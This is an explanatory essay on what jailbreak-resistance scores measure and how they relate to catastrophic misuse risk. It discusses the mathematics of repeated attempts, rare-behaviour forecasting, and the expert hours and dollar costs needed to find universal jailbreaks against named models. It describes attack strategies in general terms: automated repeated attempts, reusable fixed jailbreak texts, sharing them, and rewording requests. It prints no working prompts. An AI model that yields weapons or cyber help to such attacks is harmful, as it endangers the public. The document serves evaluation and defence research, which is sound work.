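# Average-case jailbreak resistance and worst-case misuse risk

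## What do jailbreak-resistance percentages measure?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help its developer meant to withhold. Developers and outside testers measure how well models resist jailbreaks, and they usually publish the percentage of harmful requests that a model declined or the percentage of attacks that worked. Some current figures look very good. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, listed a 2.9% chance that an attack would get help with biological weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. People disagree about what such a figure implies about the danger of a catastrophe, partly because they treat quite different measurements as if they were the same.

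### The safeguards around a hosted model

Most users reach the strongest models through servers the developer runs, so the developer can place several safeguards between a user and a harmful answer.

Refusal training changes the model itself. As *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of national-security risks, describes, the developer trains the model to recognise malicious requests and refuse them by apologising or explaining the harm the requests could do.

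Safety classifiers are separate automated systems that screen requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. A block doesn't always look like a refusal to the user. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which replied instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anyone testing such a system has to decide how to score the weaker model's replies.

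Refusal training can fail while the classifiers still work. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version of the model with its classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused them, so an ordinary customer would never have seen the weakness. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of the requests without the classifiers.

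Other safeguards work after the model has answered. Offline monitoring analyses past conversations to find misuse. Account-level enforcement means warnings, suspensions, bans and reports to the authorities, which apply to a user rather than a single request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also includes control over who gets access, and its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that developers typically combine such measures because none is reliable alone. Anthropic uses access control for its current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, so a resistance score for one would not hold for the other.

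Published percentages reflect only some of the safeguards against misuse. A test that scores each answer as it arrives measures refusal training and classifiers, but not whether the user would have been banned the next day.

### Three different scores

The simplest score is the refusal rate on direct requests, which is the share of plainly worded harmful requests that a model refuses. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives results for BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts written by PhD-level experts. In early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts and Grok 4.7 refused about 80%. The test imitates a person who asks outright and gives up when the model refuses. Every question counts equally, so a model that answers the most dangerous question in the set can score the same as one that answers the mildest.

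An attack success rate on a fixed set of known jailbreaks simulates a more resourceful attacker, who collects other people's techniques and uses them unchanged. The rate is an average over combinations of a harmful request and a technique. The simulated attacker doesn't learn from failure, because the test moves on to the next item when a technique fails. HarmBench, an older benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours, is run both with and without jailbreaks, so a model's "HarmBench score" can refer to either test. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, one widely used leaderboard puts each behaviour to the model directly, whereas the original test wraps the behaviours in 16 attack methods.

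Developers report some of these measurements separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for challenging prompts, static jailbreaks and jailbreaks that run over several turns. A model can improve on one measurement while getting worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests than its predecessor, mainly on illegal substances, but improved in longer conversations about biological weapons.

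Other percentages come from contests in which people attack models however they like and change their approach when an attack fails. Gray Swan runs such contests, called Arena, hides the models' identities and has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In its November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Contestants resemble motivated attackers with plenty of time, except that they don't have to fear a ban or the police. Arena also collects attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads, so not all of its figures concern weapons.

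A jailbreak success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per message or per person. Gray Swan reports that in one set of Arena attacks on 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks. That is a success rate of 2.8% per message, but 1,179 of the people, or 26%, got at least one break. The per-message rate pools everyone's attempts, including those of people who never succeeded, and the people who did succeed averaged more than 130 breaks each.

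These kinds of score overlap somewhat. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* page describes a test of 995 prompts from conversations in which people had attacked a model freely. (A red team is a group that a developer pays or invites to attack its safeguards, so that it can find weaknesses before real attackers do.) Reusing the transcripts turns a free attack into a fixed set, because nobody adapts the old prompts to the new model's particular weaknesses.

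Some testers have stopped measuring resistance in percentages. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, looks for universal jailbreaks and estimates the dollar cost of finding one. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) requires it to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, would not count.

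### What one published figure means

Gray Swan's biological score is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, measured over a private collection of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9%, meaning that roughly three attempts in a hundred succeed. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released in the same week, scored 6.2%. For help with chemical weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7%.

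The first figure covers a single attempt, so it does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra stops 97.1% of attackers. An attacker's chance of breaking the model rises quickly with repeated attempts. A successful break does not necessarily provide uplift, which is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success above what other available tools allow, because the answer may be wrong or repeat what any textbook contains.

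The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, is a composite of five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques (*Toward a safer future*, 1 December 2026). The harms covered include offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, child safety and self-harm. Because a model that refused everything would top a table of refusal rates, the index also counts how often each model answers harmless requests of the same type, and averages the two, giving refusals more weight.

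The result is useful to a company choosing a model, but it is not the probability of a successful attack. Suppose the score were a weighted average that counted refusals of harmful requests twice and answers to harmless ones once. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 72% of harmless ones would score 90. A model with 90% on both would also score 90, but it would fail on harmful requests ten times as often.

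Artificial Analysis says its tests simulate how a motivated actor could engage with each model. It therefore tests proprietary models through the developer's own service. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, since a motivated actor could do the same. That seems the right choice for a question about misuse, but it means the index compares some models with their outer safeguards on and others with none.

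### Why scores from different tests do not compare

In July 2026, Cisco researchers reported that they had obtained biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Constantin (2026) publicized the result widely in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. This figure and Gray Swan's 2.9% can both be correct, because the two groups tested different models in different ways.

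*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, sets out when two attack success rates can be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. No medical journal would accept that comparison, but they find equivalent ones in well-cited jailbreak studies.

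The number of attempts has the clearest effect on these percentages. One study reported that its own jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against a Llama 2 model, while a rival method succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the winning method could pick the best of 392 answers per request, while the rival had only one. With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries produce at least one success about 98% of the time. They then sent each harmful request to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times without any jailbreak, and counted a success if any answer complied. This gave a success rate of 83%. An earlier evaluation had reported 31% for the same requests on a single try, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two experiments did not use identical judges, so the rates can't be compared exactly, but it looks as if much of the success credited to jailbreak methods may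 come from repeated attempts.

The percentage also depends on which requests are tested. That same evaluation used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including some that asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. A model that answers harmless prompts like these gets a worse score, even though answering them is sensible.

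Somebody, or more often another AI model, also has to judge whether each answer is harmful. Judges make two sorts of error: they miss real breaks and they flag harmless answers. If α is the true success rate, then

reported rate = (share of real breaks caught) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α).

The paper gives an example of two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The reported failure rates are 46% and 60% if the judge catches 76% of real breaks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. The problem gets worse when real breaks are rare, as they now are for the best models. A judge that catches 90% of breaks and wrongly flags just 2% of harmless answers would turn a true rate of 1% into a reported 2.9%, and most of the reported breaks would be false alarms.

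Even the same test on the same model can produce a different score a few months later, because developers adjust safeguards after release. In SecureBio's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rose from 46% to 74% between two runs. A classifier blocked nearly all the requests counted as refusals in the later run, which suggests that Google had added or tightened an outer layer of safeguards without changing the model itself.

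### Catastrophic misuse and the two arguments

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to help cause mass casualties or comparable large-scale damage. Developers worry mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) concerns malicious customers with legitimate access to a model, rather than people who steal the model.

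The most commonly discussed actor is a novice working alone. A model meets CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the underlying model can. The higher threshold, CB-2, matters more for a skilled group. A model meets it if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the underlying model did not meet CB-2. Reports on misuse usually leave states to other analysts. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus, and notes that misuse by states needs separate treatment. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against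 Extreme Misuse of AI* also deals with non-state actors.

These categories rank people by their skill with weapons, not jailbreaks. Someone bad at biology may be very good at getting around a chatbot's safeguards, so the refusal rate on direct requests may not apply to novices, and the contest results may not apply to the skilled group.

Critics of the published percentages argue that an average over many prompts or users is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because one determined attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. A model that refuses nearly everyone may still help that attacker.

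Those who put more weight on the outer safeguards reply that an attacker who gets a harmful answer still has much to do before having a weapon, and that repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice. Monitoring, account bans and quick fixes can then stop an attacker who got past the model's refusals.

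## Why can near-perfect refusal fail against one determined person?

The critics' argument, that one determined attacker needs only one working jailbreak, has four premises:

1. Every set of safeguards lets some small share of attempts through.
2. A determined person can make a great many attempts.
3. Over many attempts, a small chance each time adds up to near-certain success.
4. One success is enough to make a catastrophe possible.

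If all the premises hold, a model that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests will still fail against anyone patient enough. Defenders of the outer safeguards dispute the premise that one success is enough. The other premises concern only whether a determined person gets the answer. The evidence on them is better, but it supports some more than others.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that the attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chance of the next, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

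chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model refuses 99.9% of the time, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is then about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. If the developer cuts the chance per attempt tenfold, to 0.01%, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, or 10,000, to reach 63%. That would wear out someone typing by hand, but *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can automate the work and send thousands of attempts in parallel.

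People do persist, at least when there is prize money. Contestants in Gray Swan's set of Arena attacks sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, though a developer might ban real attackers long before they sent that many.

The same contest suggests that the formula is too simple. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, so if attempts were independent, anyone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Yet 74% of the contestants never got one. Many of them probably sent only a few messages while enthusiasts sent far more, but the chance of success also seems to have varied a great deal between people and between targets.

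### When some requests are easier to break than others

Suppose a model never helps with 99% of harmful requests, but helps 10% of the time with the remaining 1%. A test that tries each request once will still report an average success rate of 0.1% (1% × 10%). Repeated attempts on one request are no longer independent, because each failure makes it more likely that the request is one the model always refuses. After 50 failures, the chance that the request can succeed has fallen from 1% to about 0.005%, so the attacker has little reason to keep trying it.

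| Attempts on one request | Chance of success if every request breaks 0.1% of the time | Chance of success if 1% of requests break 10% of the time and the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 1.0% |

A persistent attacker can eventually get the evenly vulnerable model to answer any request. Against the unevenly vulnerable model, persistence works only on the breakable 1% of requests, where 44 attempts are enough for a 99% chance of success. Someone who needs the answer to one particular question will therefore probably never get it, but someone who would settle for any harmful answer can move to a new question after each refusal, which brings the chance of success back to 63% after 1,000 attempts.

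The average can also make a model look much safer than it is. Imagine a test set in which one prompt in a thousand works every time, on any request, and the other 999 never work. The average is again 0.1%, but a person who knows the right prompt succeeds on the first attempt. An average of 0.1% is therefore compatible with a 1% chance of success, a 63% chance or a certainty for someone who makes 1,000 attempts at one request.

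Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng and colleagues repeatedly attacked 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and used a beta distribution to model how vulnerability varied between requests. A beta distribution is a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). In one simulation they used α = 0.4 and β = 4, which means the average attempt succeeds 9% of the time. If every request had that rate, 100 attempts on each would break practically all of them. Because the rates vary, 100 attempts break about 74% of the requests and 1,000 break about 89%.

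A ranking based on single attempts can therefore reverse when an attacker keeps trying. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than its rival on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, it had broken 93% of the requests, compared with the rival's 75%. Feng and colleagues predicted success at 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The error was 12 points when they treated each request's observed success rate as exact, which counts a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. They tested only GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both far weaker than current models, so the percentages do not carry over to current models even if the pattern does.

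*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that the long-run outcome of repeated attempts depends on the requests where the model is safest. If the model is almost perfectly safe on some requests, the share of requests not yet jailbroken declines slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of getting past refusal, that share declines exponentially, much as in the simple formula. In the paper's experiments, a strong attack moved a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, from the slow pattern to the fast one, while the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed in the slow pattern. This gives some support to defenders of refusal, because repetition alone does wear down a weak model, but a stronger one seems to have some requests on which attempts rarely succeed.

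### Attackers choose their prompts and share them

A sensible attacker would look for a more effective attack instead of repeating attempts of typical quality, as we have assumed so far. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that this model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once they added one fixed piece of text, a rate no one could have calculated from the 0.3%.

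Wording matters even without a jailbreak. For *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, with a single question each time and no second try. Changing only the stated reason for a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. An attacker can use whichever wording works, which a score averaged over many wordings does not reflect.

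Whether a jailbreak succeeds also depends on who is attacking. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one AI model tried to jailbreak another. For each target, they looked at the highest success rate any attacker achieved, since a single strong attacker is enough. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted attacks better than their capability would suggest, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a sign that heavy safety tuning can extend a system's useful life.

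That makes it less certain that all safeguards leak. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. However, the forecast applies a trend seen in AI attackers to people, who might keep up by using a capable open-weight model. For current models, the evidence is mostly about the cost of finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, so finding one would be expensive but may still be possible.

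Only one person has to do the work of finding a jailbreak. Suppose 10,000 people look for one and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. On average, about ten will succeed, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000. If one of the ten publishes the technique, all 10,000 people can use it, and the 0.1% figure no longer applies to any of them.

A jailbreak technique is much more useful to others if it works reliably, but the usual scores don't always show whether it does. A technique that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreaks, therefore proposes counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro (May 2026) describes the sort of technique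 that would meet this standard: a single fixed text that people can reuse across many requests, so that even low-skilled users can obtain harmful content at scale. Panfilov and colleagues note that several strategies devised by people also transferred strongly to other models once they were known.

In practice, sharing jailbreaks works less well than this might suggest. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on nearly 98,000 AI-related discussion threads from underground cybercrime forums and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. Users asked for and shared jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods were increasingly hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to sharing jailbreaks for open models that run offline. Those jailbreaks keep working because the models never update,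 but the models are slower and generally less useful. Even so, a week with a working jailbreak for a hosted model could be long enough for someone who already knows what to ask.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas models in use process billions a day. A test that small can miss a failure even if its queries are perfectly representative. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Over a million queries after release, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%. Even zero failures in 1,000 test queries is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 0.3%.

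In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the worst outcome at deployment from a small test. They first replace the yes-or-no result for each query with its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to that query will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused in the test might still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. Testers can measure this probability by sampling many answers, or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular text.

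They then look only at the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The worst of 1,000 queries will tend to have a higher elicitation probability, p, than the worst of 100, and the forecast depends on how fast this maximum rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions, −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

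Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10^(−6)) chance of drawing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^(−4)) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight-line trend holds, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a third, to −2.67 at 10,000 and −1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then succeed about 1.7% of the time, even though the model almost certainly gave no dangerous answer in the test.

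Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using an AI model to write the queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% did. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries, including typical ones, underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error here because they give developers false confidence.

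The worst single query is not the only concern. If each query has its own probability of success, p₁, p₂ and so on, the repeated-attempt formula becomes

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues found that the total risk across all users could be high even when no individual query was likely to work. One person's share of that risk may be tiny.

The margin of a factor of ten in either direction is wide enough that a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful text, not of any useful answer. In a smaller check with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude, far short of billions of queries. More seriously for the worst-case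 argument, the method assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks that assumption and will probably do better than the forecast.

### Attackers who give up early

Defenders of refusal rates can fairly reply that many people who ask for dangerous help may not be determined. Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful answer, of whom 990 give up after five attempts and ten carry on for 5,000. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, about 676 people get an answer. If the developer reduces that chance to 0.1%, the total falls by 98%, to about 15. About five of those are casual askers, and the rest are practically all of the persistent people the critics have in mind.

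Much of the disagreement is about which of these people could cause a catastrophe. Making a weapon capable of mass casualties takes sustained work, so critics can reasonably argue that anyone patient enough to do it will not be put off by five refusals. But that may not follow, because a person can be stubborn about a grievance and still conclude, after a few refusals, that the chatbot is useless or that somebody is watching.

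The cybercrime forums offer some evidence that refusals hold back casual users. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough friction and cost to limit what novices do with AI at scale, which they call possibly counter-intuitive for a critical paper. When they added data up to July 2026, jailbreaks were still a major forum topic but had become increasingly elaborate. But they also write that guardrails "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers", so their evidence supports the reply without refuting the critics.

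The evidence is also about cybercrime rather than biological weapons. Novice cybercriminals can fall back on ready-made attack scripts, so they lose little by giving up on a chatbot, but someone trying to make a biological weapon has no such easy substitute. Open forums also include only people who discuss their methods in public, and a skilled group with a working jailbreak would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

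There is much less evidence about violent attackers. *Guardrails Under Test* reports more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. It also asserts that ordinary users start to escalate within minutes of a refusal, but offers no data on how many do. The count of plots does not show how many of the people involved had been refused, or how often they tried again. It could not include anyone who gave up on the idea after a refusal, because that person never became a case. Developers could answer much of this from their own logs by counting how many users try again after a refused weapons request, and how many times.

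## How hard are current safeguards to break?

Some testers measure how much work an attacker must do to find a jailbreak that keeps working, which a success rate per attempt doesn't measure. They count either hours of expert time or the dollar cost of an automated search. Their results differ more than a hundredfold between leading models, and almost as widely between kinds of harm on the same model.

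### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) describes an early test of this kind. Anthropic trained safety classifiers on machine-written examples based on a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it called a constitution. The headline result was an average over 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts worked, compared with 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing power use by about 24% and wrongly blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

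Anthropic had already run a private bug bounty on an earlier prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win, a contestant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single technique. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical for everyday use.

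The more practical version then went online for a week as a public challenge, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. In about 3,700 hours of combined effort, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The 4.4% average did not indicate that this could happen. A technique with an independent 4.4% chance of success on each of eight questions would get through all eight on the first try about once in 70 billion times. The winner's odds were much better, because a technique that gets past a classifier on one question often gets past it on the next.

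The 3,700 hours include the time of 335 people who never finished. The challenge lasted only a week, so the winner can't have spent more than about 168 hours. That still seems like a lot of work by the standards of early 2025, when people routinely broke chatbots in minutes.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its own experts take to break safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. AISI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it reliably produces forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

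Safeguards now take longer to break, at least on the best-defended models. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The 10 minutes cover the time needed to find and apply a published attack but not the work of inventing it, whereas the later system required a new attack. AISI also doesn't name the two systems, so some of the increase might reflect a difference between companies rather than six months of progress.

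The time needed to break safeguards varies widely between companies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about AISI's work, compared recent models from different providers and gave times of about 30 minutes for some and five hours for others. The time varied even more between kinds of harm. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only 10 minutes on other harmful requests.

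AISI attributes this unevenness to how companies spend their effort. A developer can train a classifier for one category of misuse, but it will do nothing about the others. Biological weapons may also be easier to guard against than other topics, because a developer can block more of the dangerous requests without hindering legitimate users. A 10-minute jailbreak posted online or a developer's report of strong biological safeguards may therefore show very little about the model's safeguards in other categories.

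Greater intelligence alone doesn't seem to make a model much safer. Using attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, AISI found that models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues, however, found that attacks succeed less often against more capable targets. The two results are compatible if the attackers' ability also matters, because Panfilov and colleagues compared each target with the AI model attacking it, whereas AISI's attackers were people whose skill did not depend on the target.

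Hours of expert time are still a "pretty rough metric", according to Davies, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Davies also says that AISI's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods every time the defenders have made progress. If so, a safeguard that took an expert seven hours to break in 2025 is stronger than one that would have taken an expert seven hours in 2024, and the increase in hours understates how much safeguards improved. For the same reason, the time needed to break a model's safeguards may fall after its release as attackers learn.

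AISI's 2026 results support the same conclusion. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later in the year, it tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card, an expert developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI sent had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates, and no AISI time has been published for the version that customers received.

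Developers often describe attackers' effort less precisely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes from internal and external tests that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". On a benchmark in which a model builds working attacks on a web browser's code, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. The attempts contained no jailbreaks, so this 99.3% rate is an average for users who don't try to hide what they are doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but doesn't estimate how much time or money a jailbreak would take.

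### FAR.AI's price list

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's public ranking, estimated that cost by attacking several companies' models with the same set of jailbreaks. Its main results come from tests in July 2026.

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, far too many to test, so the team drew 1,000 combinations, or variants, at random. An experienced red-teamer built another 500 from the components that tend to work in practice.

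They tried the variants on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). To save money, they tested in rounds and treated each domain separately. A variant first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. Variants that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests in the domain and needed at least 54 successes to meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The first round probably discarded few good variants, because one with a true success rate of 75% would pass it about 97% of the time.

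| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A jailbreak had to work in only one of the five domains to count as universal in this table, though many of the expert-guided ones worked in three or more. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored their variants to any particular model, so an attacker who focused on Grok might do even better.

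Newer versions weren't always safer. Ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for biological requests against the older Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was as easy to break as Grok 4.3 or easier.

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the total cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The totals work out to about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real attacker would want only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who tests each variant on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. Outside biology, this attacker would spend between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

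The two methods can give very different cost estimates for the same model. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, quotes $24 for a cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5, while the method that models a single attacker gives $206. The higher figure includes the cost of making sure a jailbreak is reliable. It also accounts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different tricks. An attacker who skipped the quick screening test would pay even more, up to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues got the same order of models under every set of assumptions they used, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

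These prices cover only the developer's charges for using the model. They leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which a real attacker might not have, and of replacing banned accounts.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues give a cost of more than $14,200 in every domain. They couldn't calculate it in the same way as the others, because they had found no universal jailbreaks to count. In simplified form, their estimate is

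expected cost = cost of testing one variant × (variants tested ÷ universal jailbreaks among them),

with a further adjustment for near-duplicates. If the number of universal jailbreaks is zero, the cost becomes infinite. But finding none in 1,000 variants doesn't prove that none exist, so they replaced the zero with the largest number that the result could reasonably allow.

Suppose a search of this size would find λ universal jailbreaks on average. The chance that it finds none is then about e^(−λ), which is 37% if λ is 1, 5% if λ is 3, and lower still if λ is higher. Timm and colleagues could therefore be 95% confident that λ was no more than 3. By the same reasoning, a true failure rate as high as 0.3% is still plausible after zero failures in 1,000 test queries.

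With three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 variants, an attacker would have to test about 333 variants for each success. At $14,200 per success, each variant costs roughly $43 to test. If universal jailbreaks are rarer than this, each success costs more, and if none exist, testing more variants will not find one.

The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true average were exactly $14,200, someone who spent a tenth of that would still have a nearly 10% chance of succeeding. FAR.AI's claim that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 is therefore a little too strong.

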